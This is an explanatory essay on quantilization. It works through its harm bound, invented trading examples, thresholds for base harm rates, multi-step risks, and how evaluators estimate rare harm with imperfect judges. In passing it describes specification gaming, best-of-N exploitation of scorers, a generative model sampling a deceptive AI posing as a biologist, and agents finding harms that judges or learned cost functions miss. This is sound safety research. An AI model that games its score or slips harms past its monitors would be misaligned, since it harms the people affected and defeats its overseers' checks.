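# Validating a Base Distribution for Quantilization: Estimating the Probability of Dangerous Actions

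## What a quantilizer needs from its base distribution

A quantilizer is a decision rule for artificial agents that draws an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of a distribution its designers already trust, whereas a maximizer takes the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in 2015. It is meant to let an agent do better than its human examples without adopting the strange and harmful strategies that hard optimization tends to find. A mathematical guarantee limits how much more harm the quantilizer does than the trusted distribution would, so it offers little protection if that distribution already does a lot of harm.

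### The trouble with maximizing a score

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they write a stand-in score, and a system that searches hard enough for a high score will often reach it in a way they didn't intend. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners scored points by circling in one spot to hit the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives an example with higher stakes, an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market and whose score doesn't depend on whether it causes a crash.

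This can happen even when an agent isn't learning. In "best-of-N" sampling, a model produces N candidate answers, a second model scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method can be exploited when the scores are accurate only on typical answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where drawing more candidates increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a rising score can hide flat or falling performance whether the optimizer adjusts a model's weights, picks among its outputs or rewrites its prompts.

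### The definition, worked by hand

An action is whatever the agent chooses at one time, such as a trade, a reply or a complete plan. The guarantee covers one choice, so an agent that quantilizes two successive choices separately, at 10% each, can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as the trusted source would. In tasks with many steps, Carey therefore treats a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, as a single action.

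The trusted source is the base distribution, written γ (gamma), which gives each action a probability γ(a). The proxy utility U(a) is the score that ranks the actions. The cost function c(a) is the harm that U leaves out, so that what the designers really want is U(a) − c(a). Cost is zero or positive, and nobody has it written down; if they had, they could subtract it and maximize the difference. Averaging c over draws from the base gives the base's expected cost:

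C(γ) = Σ γ(a)·c(a), summed over all actions.

Sometimes it is enough to classify each action as harmful or not. The designers then define a harmful set H of unacceptable actions, and the base harm rate is γ(H), the probability that one draw from the base distribution lands in H. All of these quantities depend on the context, the situation in which the agent chooses. For a language model, the context is the prompt, and a different prompt gives a different distribution over replies.

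In this example, a trading agent's base distribution is what the firm's human traders would do on one particular morning, when they have ten options. The numbers are invented, and harm is far more frequent than any firm could tolerate, to keep the arithmetic simple. Utility and cost are in the same units. We can include a cost column only because the example is made up.

| Action | γ(a) | U(a) | c(a) | γ, running total | 0.1-quantilizer |
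|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a crash and set one off | 0.001 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Place fake orders to move a price | 0.009 | 20 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Buy ahead of an index change | 0.030 | 12 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| Exploit a price gap between exchanges | 0.040 | 9 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| Short an overpriced stock | 0.050 | 7 | 2 | 0.130 | 0.20 |
| Hedge with options | 0.080 | 5 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
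| Buy on good earnings news | 0.120 | 4 | 0 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Sell a losing stock | 0.150 | 2 | 0 | 0.480 | 0 |
| Move money into an index fund | 0.220 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Hold everything | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

We build the 0.1-quantilizer by going down the ranking until the total base probability reaches q = 0.1. The top four actions add up to 0.08, so we include all of their probability. Shorting the overpriced stock would bring the total to 0.13, so we include only 0.02 of its 0.05. Lower-ranked actions get probability zero. We then divide the included probabilities by 0.1 so that they add up to one, which gives the last column.

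For a general q and a finite list of actions, Carey's definition gives each action above the threshold probability γ(a)/q, the threshold action the remaining probability, and any action below the threshold zero. When several actions tie at the threshold, Carey allows any order among them, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the probability in proportion to γ. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero probability under the base.

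In the table, the traders average a proxy utility of 2.7 at an expected cost of 2.0. The 0.1-quantilizer averages 10.9 at an expected cost of 19.4. A maximizer sets off the crash every time, with a proxy utility of 50 and a cost of 1,000.

### The bound and its proof

The central result, which has a three-line proof, is that the expected cost under the quantilizer's distribution Q is at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by q.

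1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.
2. Since c(a) is never negative, Q(a)·c(a) ≤ γ(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Summing over all actions, C(Q) ≤ C(γ)/q.

Only the first line needs an argument. Q(a) equals γ(a)/q for actions above the threshold and zero for actions below it. The threshold action gets the remaining probability. This cannot exceed γ(a)/q, because the threshold action and those ranked above it together hold at least q of the base's probability. For instance, shorting the stock is the threshold action in the example, and it gets a probability of 0.20, below its limit of 0.50.

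The proof never uses the values of c, so the bound holds for every non-negative cost function. If holding everything were the only harmful action in the table, the quantilizer would do no harm, since it never holds. The worst case puts all the harm inside the top slice, and the table comes close, with a cost of 19.4 against a bound of 20. With fake orders and the crash as the harmful set, the harm rate rises from 1% under the base to 10% under the quantilizer, a harm ratio of 10, which is the largest that q = 0.1 permits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, though no particular apple is known to be good.

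Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound. It can select an action only if that action appears among the N draws, which has probability at most N·γ(a). Its expected cost is therefore at most N times that of the base distribution, which is why a large N is dangerous and a small one much less so.

The second line of the proof can fail if c can be negative, meaning that the part U leaves out can also be a benefit. The base might then combine large hidden harms with large hidden benefits and look mild on average, while the quantilizer keeps the harms and drops the benefits. Carey shows that if the hidden benefit of any action is at most b, and the base's hidden effects come to a net expected loss of at most k, then the quantilizer's expected hidden loss can reach k/q + (1 − q)b/q. With q = 0.1, k = 2 and b = 5, that is 65, where the simple bound would give 20. With no limit on b, only plain imitation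 of the base (q = 1) keeps a guarantee. MIRI gives a similar warning about Taylor's result, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Why no other rule does better on the same terms

Taylor also proved a kind of converse. For a given q, the q-quantilizer gets the most proxy utility of any strategy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. Some of these functions assign a cost to only one action, so the requirement prevents a strategy from making any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The best strategy under that cap gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

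In the table, moving the 0.20 probability from shorting the stock to buying ahead of the index change raises the average score from 10.9 to 11.9. But that purchase then has a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.03 in the base. If it is the one harmful option, the expected cost is nearly 17 times the base's.

Other ways of mixing imitation with optimization are worse at limiting losses. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that agents that maximize a weighted sum of score and closeness to human behaviour tend to settle on one fixed action. When the space of actions is very large, any one action has almost no probability under the base distribution, and the possible loss has no limit. The possible loss is also unlimited for any strategy that takes an action the base never takes.

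The quantilizer is optimal in this sense only for a designer who knows nothing about c except its sign and its average under γ. A designer who can recognize the crash in the table will do better than the quantilizer by removing it before the draw.

### The number someone has to supply

The bound is 1/q times C(γ). The designers choose 1/q, but C(γ) is a property of the base distribution, and the proof does not show how to find it.

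Subtracting cost from utility in the table gives a net utility of 0.7 for the traders and −8.5 for the quantilizer, so the quantilizer did worse than the people it learned from even though it stayed within its bound. If both manipulations were a thousand times rarer and the spare probability went to holding everything, the quantilizer's net utility would be about 8.7 and the traders' 2.4. The scores, the quantile and the procedure are identical in the two cases, so an engineer looking only at those could not tell which case applied. How rare harm has to be depends on the stakes and on q.

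Taylor's other arguments for the rule also depend on the base distribution. Quantilizing is a version of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough result. A standard objection to satisficing is that an agent could get a good enough result by building a maximizer and handing over the job. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid this if such a handover is very improbable under γ. In another of its examples, an agent with the task of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease, and the quantilizer is again protected because the plan is improbable under γ. Both answers are good if γ does make these plans improbable.

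*Embedded Agency* rearranges the bound so that a designer chooses an acceptable risk r and sets the quantile to the base distribution's expected error divided by r. This is useful if the designer knows the expected error. The survey then raises the questions of how to estimate that error and where trusted distributions come from.

MIRI's announcement suggests using human behaviour as the base, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to perform it. *When to use quantilization* supports this choice by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the instructions, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, however, so in practice the base would be a model of it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum essay, proposes training a generative model on what people write and do, then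 prompting it with the task. The base could also be a policy already in use. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the present-day recipe as training a policy that one thinks is safe, such as a language model, and then choosing among its top-scoring samples.

The less directly a base distribution reflects human behavior, the weaker the case for trusting it. Carey notes that his own quantilizers learned from samples of human play, so they could only approximate the distribution that the theorem covers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns about the tail of a language model's distribution. A prompt that asks for a good and capable person may produce someone who only thinks he is good, and at small q the top-scoring samples may include the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The essay concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more dangerous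 to the extent that it makes it more powerful. One commenter objects that the proper comparison is with systems that have no such base at all, and that an unsafe training distribution is probably a bigger worry than the safety lost through filtering.

That reply seems right about where the difficulty lies. The proof is sound and the procedure is simple, so the case for any particular quantilizer depends on evidence about C(γ), and it is not obvious what evidence would be enough. Half of the traders' expected cost in the table comes from an action they take on one morning in a thousand, and an observer without the cost column would have to recognize that action as harmful when it occurred.

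## How low the base harm rate must be

A designer who has chosen a quantile can work backwards from the bound to find how often the base distribution may do harm. Let the cost function be 1 for every action in the harmful set H and 0 for every other action. A distribution's expected cost is then the same as its harm rate, so the bound becomes Q(H) ≤ γ(H)/q. If the designer will accept a probability of at most ε (epsilon) that any one action is harmful, the bound is enough whenever γ(H)/q ≤ ε, which rearranges to

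γ(H) ≤ qε.

With q = 0.01 and ε = one in a million, the base harm rate has to be one in 100 million or lower, because selecting from the top 1% can make harm 100 times as likely. If the base harm rate is above ε, no choice of q brings the bound down to ε, since q can't be larger than 1 and even plain imitation (q = 1) would be too risky.

Some quantilizers with a more harmful base distribution would still meet the tolerance because their harmful actions happen to score badly. A designer who knows only γ(H) can't count on this, since all the harmful actions might rank in the top q fraction. In that case, the harm rate is exactly γ(H)/q, provided γ(H) is no larger than q.

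A harm rate also doesn't measure severity. In the trading example, the fake orders are nine times as common as the crash, but the crash accounts for half of the expected cost. A designer who cares about severity can set a tolerable expected cost K and require C(γ) ≤ qK. This also limits the probability of a disaster. Actions that cost t or more can't have a total probability above C(γ)/t under the base, because they alone would then push the average cost above C(γ). Their probability under the quantilizer is therefore at most C(γ)/(qt). For actions costing 1,000 in the trading table, that bound is 2/(0.1 × 1,000), or 2%, and the actual probability is 1%. But a low harm rate, even one in 100 million, doesn't limit expected cost unless there is also a limit on how bad a single action can be.

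A firm might instead set a relative tolerance and only want to be sure that quantilizing beats copying its traders. The 0.1-quantilizer raises the average score by 8.2, from 2.7 to 10.9, while the expected cost can rise by as much as 9 × C(γ). The gain is certain to cover the extra cost only if C(γ), the traders' expected cost, is below about 0.91, but here it is 2.0.

### Many decisions

If an agent makes T decisions, the chance of at least one harmful action is at most the sum of the chances for each decision, which is at most Tγ(H)/q. This holds even if the decisions aren't independent.

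The ceiling on total risk rises with the number of decisions. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes 365,000 a year. If each one carries a risk of one in a million, the ceiling on the year's risk is 36.5%, and the actual risk is about 31%, assuming the decisions are independent. To keep the year's risk below 1% at q = 0.01, the designer would need a base harm rate below about 2.7 in 10 billion.

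In this formula, γ(H) is the average base harm rate over the contexts the agent reaches, and the agent's earlier choices affect which contexts those are. This causes problems in long tasks.

### One base rate, very different risks

Suppose the base harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the quantile is 0.001. Of every million actions drawn from the base, about 100 are harmful, and the quantilizer picks from the 1,000 with the highest scores. If all 100 harmful actions are among those 1,000, the quantilizer does harm 10% of the time. If harm is unrelated to score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If the harmful actions all score too low to be included, the rate is zero. The base rate is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator could not tell them apart even by measuring it perfectly.

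The missing quantity is the share of the base's harm that falls in the top slice. If s is that share, then

Q(H) = s·γ(H)/q.

| Share of harm in the top slice (s) | Harm rate after selection | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% (harm unrelated to score) | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when nine in ten harmful actions score too low for the quantilizer to pick them, selection makes harm a hundred times as common.

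There is some reason to fear a large s, because the harmful shortcuts that quantilizers are meant to avoid score well. They are a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. When the tail is long, so that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

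To see why the tail matters, suppose an action's score is its true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of a high score's excess over the mean is real value. If the true values follow a bell curve but the errors have a long tail, the very highest scores are nearly all error, and the actions that earn them are about as good as average ones. A quantilizer with a moderate q rarely picks these actions, but it picks them more often as q shrinks.

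On the other hand, much of the harm people do comes from clumsiness, and a bungled action usually scores badly. A single base rate can therefore combine harm that selection removes with harm that it concentrates. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions from the base distribution is harmful, and that 99% of these are blunders that score badly and 1% are manipulation that scores well. At q = 0.001 the quantilizer never blunders but manipulates once in 1,000 decisions, which is ten times the total base harm rate. If the developers then retrain the base model and cut its blunders by 90%, the measured harm rate falls to about 1 in 90,000, but the quantilizer does as much harm as before.

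### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a trading agent makes ten decisions in a row. At each one, human traders have a 10% chance of enlarging a risky position, whatever they did earlier. No single enlargement does any harm, but ten in a row make the position big enough to ruin the firm. Human traders do this once in 10 billion runs. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.1, and enlarging always has the highest score, it enlarges every time and is certain to ruin the firm. Quantilizing makes each enlargement ten times as likely, so it makes the full sequence of ten 10 billion times as likely.

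The ceiling of Tγ(H)/q still holds here, but measuring γ(H) from the traders' own runs gives the wrong input. Harm can only happen at the tenth decision, and it happens there in one of every 10 billion of those runs, which would put the ceiling at one in a billion. The quantilizer, however, reaches the tenth decision after nine enlargements. A trader in that situation enlarges again 10% of the time, so the base harm rate there is 0.1 and the ceiling is 1. An evaluator who only watched traders would almost never see that situation.

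Ranking whole policies avoids this. An agent that draws from the best tenth of complete ten-step policies makes the ruinous sequence at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its probability is at most one in a billion. To get the same bound by quantilizing each step separately, the agent would have to draw from about the best 79% of actions at every step, which is close to plain imitation.

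This protection greatly reduces performance in long tasks. In 100 unrelated games with scores that follow a bell curve, an agent that picks from the top tenth in each game averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that picks from the top tenth of whole policies gains only about 0.18 standard deviations per game, because good and bad luck cancel out over 100 games and the total varies much less in proportion. This is at least part of the reason MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

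Taylor's remedy is to assume that the games are independent and that both utility and cost add up across them. The total expected cost is then the sum of the expected costs of the games. Quantilizing each game multiplies each term by at most 1/q, so the total also rises by at most a factor of 1/q, however many games there are, and the agent gets the full benefit in every game. A model that answers unrelated questions from different people might come close to satisfying these assumptions. The trading agent doesn't, because the harm comes from the combination of its choices.

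The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy treats the problem more generally, using a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its actions affect where it goes next. Each state has an unknown, nonnegative penalty. A reference policy replaces the base distribution, and Kosoy assumes that its average penalty is at most 1. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the worst-case value of reward minus η (eta) times the penalty, where η sets how heavily penalties weigh.

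Kosoy proves that this worst case is the reward minus η times the largest factor by which the new policy raises the frequency of visits to any state, compared with the reference policy. In the trading example, if the state includes the size of the position, a policy that always enlarges the position visits the ruinous state 10 billion times as often as the traders do. Its worst case is therefore terrible, even though it never makes any single decision more than ten times as likely.

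If rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the best policy under this rule needs to consider only the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

The calculation needs inputs that are hard to get. We must know how the environment responds to each action and how often the reference policy visits each state, including states it visits once in 10 billion runs. Kosoy left the case of an agent that must learn about its environment to future work. The calculation also misses any harm that depends on the order of events, unless the states record that order. Carey cites a 2017 analysis by Everitt and colleagues of quantilization in "ergodic" problems, where, roughly speaking, the agent can always get back to where it was. This excludes the irreversible disasters that designers worry about most.

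### Hidden benefits

All of these thresholds assume that the score leaves out only harm. Carey's formula for limited hidden benefits, k/q + (1 − q)b/q, belongs to a set of theorems about which strategy has the best worst case. Each theorem assumes that the average hidden reward (the cost with its sign reversed) is at least −k under the base distribution. Which strategy is best depends on how large the hidden harm or benefit of a single action can be.

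| Hidden reward of a single action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above b, but possibly very negative | Quantilizer | Its average score − k/q − (1 − q)b/q |
| Never below −m, but possibly very positive | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest score − m, or the base's average score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator | The base's average score − k |

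When harm has a limit and benefit doesn't, a quantilizer's guarantee can't be better than both imitation's and maximizing's. This holds even though the case seems safer than the one that suits a quantilizer. Carey's proof treats any strategy as a mixture of the base distribution and something else. In the worst case, everything the strategy adds to the base does the maximum harm m, and the benefits that kept the base's average up are in the actions the strategy neglects most. The mixture's guarantee then lies between those for imitation and maximizing. In the trading table, imitation guarantees 0.7 and maximizing guarantees 50 − m, so the firm should maximize if no action could do more than 49 of hidden harm, and imitate if a crash could cost 1,000.

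Carey proves the last row by choosing one action that a strategy takes more often than the base does and another that it takes less often. We can do the same with the trading table, ignoring its cost column. Suppose the price-gap trade has a hidden loss of 75 and holding everything has a hidden benefit of 10. Traders make the price-gap trade 4% of the time and hold 30% of the time, so the base's average hidden reward is zero. The 0.1-quantilizer makes the price-gap trade 40% of the time and never holds, so it loses 30 on average. If both hidden effects were 100 times larger, the base would still average zero, but the quantilizer would lose 3,000. Even a perfect measurement of the base's average hidden reward would therefore put no limit on the quantilizer's losses.

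An evaluator can avoid the cancellation by counting harms separately from benefits. Taylor has suggested defining an action's cost as the amount by which it is worse than doing nothing, or zero if it is no worse. Under that definition, the base in this example has an expected cost of 3, and the bound correctly limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 30. But the quantilizer can still lose benefits that the base provided. If traders prevented some harm through a habit that the score ignores, such as mentioning odd prices to a colleague, a quantilizer might drop the habit, and an evaluator who counted only harmful actions wouldn't notice.

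People have to judge how often the harm-only assumption fits real tasks. In a separate forum essay, Carey argues that it doesn't fit a fully autonomous agent, whose actions could have very large effects, good or bad, long afterwards. He thinks it might suit narrower tasks, in which a modest improvement on human performance is enough, the designers convey everything important through the score or the demonstrations, and the agent doesn't make rare, unnoticed benefits any rarer.

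### The limited-bits objection

LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* treats quantilizers more as a tool for exploring ideas than as something to build. One critic considers the whole idea a failure, arguing that choosing from the top fraction q is equivalent to letting a perfect optimizer write an answer of log2(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and about 20 at one in a million. The critic adds that people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were generally not satisfied with that approach.

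Fewer than 2^(n+1) strategies can be described in n bits or less, so if they are equally likely, each has a probability above 1/2^(n+1). A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/2^(n+1) of this distribution must therefore choose the best strategy or one equally good. Conversely, an optimizer can use a pseudo-random number generator to produce a numbered list of draws from the base. A strategy in the top 1/2^n will probably appear within a few times 2^n draws, so a little over n bits are enough to give its number. Each system can therefore match the other's score, up to some constant number of extra bits.

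Both halves compare scores, but the quantilizer's guarantee is about harm. The first half works for a base that favours strategies with short descriptions, and human behaviour is a different sort of base. "Write a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan, then do whatever it recommends" is a short instruction, but a trader is extremely unlikely to follow it on a given morning. In the second half, the optimizer picks the best of N = 2^n draws from the base (best-of-N sampling). Its expected harm is at most N times the base's, so the harm bound still holds, and a few bits of selection are dangerous when the list of draws is itself dangerous.

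The extra constant is harder to dismiss, because each additional bit doubles the harm that the bound permits. Twenty additional bits multiply it by about a million, so an equivalence "up to a constant" is much too loose for a safety argument.

The threshold is convenient to state in bits. It takes log2(1/p) bits to single out an event with probability p. The requirement γ(H) ≤ qε then means that singling out harm under the base must take at least log2(1/q) bits, the number used by the selection, plus log2(1/ε) bits, the number needed to meet the tolerance. For q = 0.01 and ε = one in a million, that is 6.6 + 19.9, or about 26.6 bits. The objection is therefore a good one against a base under which it takes only 20 bits to single out a disastrous plan, which might well be true of a language model trained on a great deal of writing about such plans.

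### Drawing many times without a bad output

In his essay on quantilizing generative models, Adam Jermyn argues that designers need a base they can sample many times without ever drawing a harmful output. He starts from the simplest implementation, which draws 1/q outputs and returns the one with the highest score. If one of those outputs is harmful and scores highest, the system will return it.

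Counting draws leads to the same threshold. The simple system makes 1/q draws for each decision, so over T decisions it makes T/q draws, and the chance that any of them is harmful is at most Tγ(H)/q. The agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day at q = 0.01 draws 36.5 million outputs a year, so its designers would need a base that could produce tens of millions of outputs with no serious harm among them. The simple system isn't quite a quantilizer, since the best of 100 draws lands in the top 1% only about 63% of the time, but the two carry almost the same risk for rare harms that score well.

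Taken literally, "never" is stricter than safety requires. A quantilizer discards low-scoring outputs, so it could be safe even if its base often produces harmful ones, as long as those score badly. Jermyn's condition is right for a designer who has to assume that harmful outputs score well, and relaxing it would require evidence about how often the top-scoring outputs are harmful.

Taylor thought an approach she called targeted impact might partly avoid the trade-off between power and safety. As MIRI describes it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the agent has low impact, without requiring low impact overall, and might then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximizing. Jermyn couldn't see how this improved on ordinary quantilization. The resulting procedure looked the same to him, and he asked readers to correct him if he had missed something.

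His essay also describes gaining power by prompting the model to imitate someone unusually capable, instead of drawing more outputs. The factor 1/q doesn't cover this method because the prompt changes γ itself. A harm rate measured under the old prompt no longer applies, and even drawing a single output may be more dangerous than before.

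## Judging harm when the true cost function is unknown

A designer who has worked out how much harm the base may do still has to check that it stays within that limit. The quantilizer's bound doesn't help, because it only limits harm relative to the base. If the traders' choices do little harm by every measure their firm has thought of but are ruinous under the true cost function, the quantilizer can be 1/q times as harmful without violating the bound. The designer therefore has to show that the base does little harm under a cost function that nobody can write down.

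### Precedent

The usual argument for the safety of a base distribution is that people have already lived with its consequences. For example, traders have been trading for a long time and people have coped with the results, so the average cost of traders' choices can't be very high, whatever the cost function is. An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't need a list of harms, since designers would leave some harms off any list.

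Taylor worked out the idea in an earlier forum essay, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The essay describes a system that makes burritos with a nanofactory, a machine that arranges individual atoms. The designers give it the exact configurations of some ordinary burritos and no examples of bad ones. A commenter explains that they don't simply ban dangerous designs because it is hard to say what counts as nanotechnology without examples, and plenty of similar things wouldn't occur to anyone.

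The system learns a probability distribution b over burritos from the examples. The factory may be unable to print some of them, so the system draws from a different distribution, f. Taylor measures how far f strays from b in "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of f(x)/b(x) for any burrito x. With k bits, no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely under f as under b, so the expected cost is at most 2^k times as high. The quantilizer's bound is the case where k is log2(1/q). If the only printable designs contained tiny hostile machines, the system would be certain to make one, and the number of bits would be enormous.

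Machine-learning theorists study a harder problem with a similar name, positive-only learning. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning an unknown concept only from examples inside it, then being tested on cases that include some from outside it. Taylor's system doesn't have to find the boundary of acceptable burritos, because it only has to avoid making anything much more common than it was. Taylor admits that the system would classify every new recipe as unnatural, including the harmless ones, and so could end up unable to act.

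The examples may also share a feature by accident. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* describes a case where a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain, so every burrito in the training set is slightly radioactive and the system learns that burritos are radioactive. Trading records taken only from years of falling interest rates have the same problem.

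A track record also leaves out harm that is too rare to have happened yet. Suppose 1,000 traders have each made ten choices a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, without a disaster. These 50 million choices rule out, at 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 6 in 100 million. A designer with q = 0.01 who tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per choice needs a base rate of one in 100 million or lower, so the record would have to be six times longer. The record is also biased, because firms that were ruined by a trader aren't around to supply theirs.

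Some harm takes a long time to appear. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes collects a steady premium for years and then loses far more in a week. Until that week, every sale looks harmless. If a kind of harm takes ten years to surface, only the choices made in the first ten years of a 20-year record are evidence about it, and only if someone traces the damage back to them.

Other harm appears only when many copies of an agent act at once. In the trading table, human traders exploit a price gap on 4% of mornings and the 0.1-quantilizer does so on 40%. Suppose the market can absorb 100 of these trades in a morning but would crash with more. On a typical morning, about 40 of 1,000 independent human traders make the trade, and the number almost never reaches 100. About 400 of 1,000 quantilizer copies make it, so the market crashes on the first day, even though each copy stays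 within its cap and the record contains many price-gap trades that did no harm. Taylor noticed a similar problem in the burrito case. One burrito drawn from f may be only slightly unnatural, but a large number of them could reveal most of f, which might itself contain dangerous messages.

A deeper difficulty is that people have lived with the net result of the traders' choices, while the bound depends on the harms alone. Taylor illustrates this with butterfly effects. Making a single burrito could change the course of history for the worse or, just as easily, for the better. These effects cancel in ordinary life, but if we count only the harm, the expected cost is huge. One bit of unnaturalness would then be enough to remove the half of burritos with good effects and keep the harmful half.

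To do this, the selection would have to separate the lucky burritos from the unlucky ones, which a flavour score presumably can't do. A very capable optimizer might be able to, and Taylor hoped for some way to limit how far a bounded computation could exploit such effects. A commenter under the essay is less hopeful, and raises the problem of hidden benefits that Carey's theorems describe, which a good track record doesn't solve.

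### Costs that a program can learn

One reply to Taylor's 2015 essay on quantilizers proposed considering only cost functions that a program can compute efficiently and learn, instead of every cost function. Designers would train two models side by side. One would look for a cost function under which the agent does much more harm than the base, and the other would adjust the agent to score well while keeping the excess harm small. The commenter liked that this gives a practical algorithm, close to existing methods for training a system to imitate an expert. It would also let the agent search for good actions when q is so small that drawing 1/q samples takes too long.

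Another suggestion in the same discussion needs no cost function. A second system sees an action that came from either the agent or the base, with equal chances, and may bet that it came from the agent. A correct bet earns 1 and a wrong bet loses 1/q. Betting on an action a is therefore profitable on average only if the agent's probability of taking it is above γ(a)/q, the cap that a quantilizer obeys. If the agent were a maximizer that always set off the crash, then at q = 0.1 the bettor would win 1,000 times for each loss, earning 1,000 for every 10 it lost.

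Both methods protect only against harm that the second model can recognize. In the trading table, betting on a crash and shorting an overpriced stock are both bets that a price will fall. Suppose every learnable cost function gives them the same cost, because the model's input includes only the direction of the trade. Their combined probability under the base distribution is 0.051, so at q = 0.1 the agent may take one or the other up to 51% of the time. It can put all of that 51% on the crash, which scores higher. The crash is then 510 times as likely as it was among the traders, while the original bound would allow only ten times. The expected cost from the crash alone is 510, while the original bound for all harms together was 20.

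If the designer replaces the unknown cost function with computable ones, samples from the base distribution can test whether its average cost under those functions is low. But this gives up the main attraction of relying on precedent, which is that it covers harms nobody had thought of. Training an agent against a learned cost function also rewards it for finding high-scoring actions whose harm the function misses.

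### What a judge's verdicts imply

In practice, evaluators usually draw samples from the base and ask a judge whether each one is harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Let p be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful actions the judge flags, and f the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake. The share of all samples that it flags is then

r = sp + f(1 − p).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of the judge's sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f).

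If the judge flags nothing in 10,000 samples, the flag rate r is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Since r is at least sp, where s is the fraction of harmful actions the judge catches and p is the harm rate, p is at most about 0.03% divided by s. That limit is about 0.03% for a kind of harm the judge nearly always catches, but 3% for a kind it catches 1% of the time. In the second case, the sample could contain 300 harmful actions even though the judge flagged none.

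An average s can hide this. In the earlier example of blunders and manipulation, a judge that catches every blunder but no manipulation has an s of 99%, yet it misses all the harm the quantilizer does.

False alarms, by contrast, make the measured rate too high. Suppose the true rate p is one in a million and the false alarm rate f is 0.1%. A million samples then contain about one harmful action and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is real and the measured rate is about a thousand times too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that false alarms dominate when violations are rare, because their effect on the relative error grows as f/p.

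The standard repair solves the formula for p:

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must do better than guessing (s > f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the estimate is unbiased if s and f are known exactly. Usually they aren't, so evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, a batch of samples that people have also labelled.

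Correcting for the judge's false positives works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. If the probability of harm p is one in a million and the false-positive rate f is 0.1%, the evaluator has to subtract 0.1% from a flag rate that is larger by only one part in a thousand. Even reducing the standard error of the estimate of f to the size of p would take about a billion labelled harmless samples. Having people review every flag and discard the false ones takes far less work, at about 1,000 reviews per million samples. This removes the false alarms but leaves the harms the judge missed uncounted.

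Measuring s is harder because evaluators need real harms to test the judge on. If one sample in a million is harmful, people would have to read about 100 million samples to find 100 harms. Evaluators therefore calibrate on harms they have written or provoked, which may be easier to spot than the ones the base produces unprompted. *Measuring the Prevalence* warns that if the riskiest items are also the hardest to label, error rates from a convenient validation set are wrong, and so is any correction that uses them.

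*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. With s = 15% and f = 13%, an error of one percentage point in r moves the estimate of p by 50 percentage points. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a way to certify a failure rate with an imperfect judge at a 5% significance level, but its experiments use thresholds between 1% and 99%. The lowest is a million times the one-in-100-million rate that a quantilizer at q = 0.01 might need.

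### How often current judges are wrong

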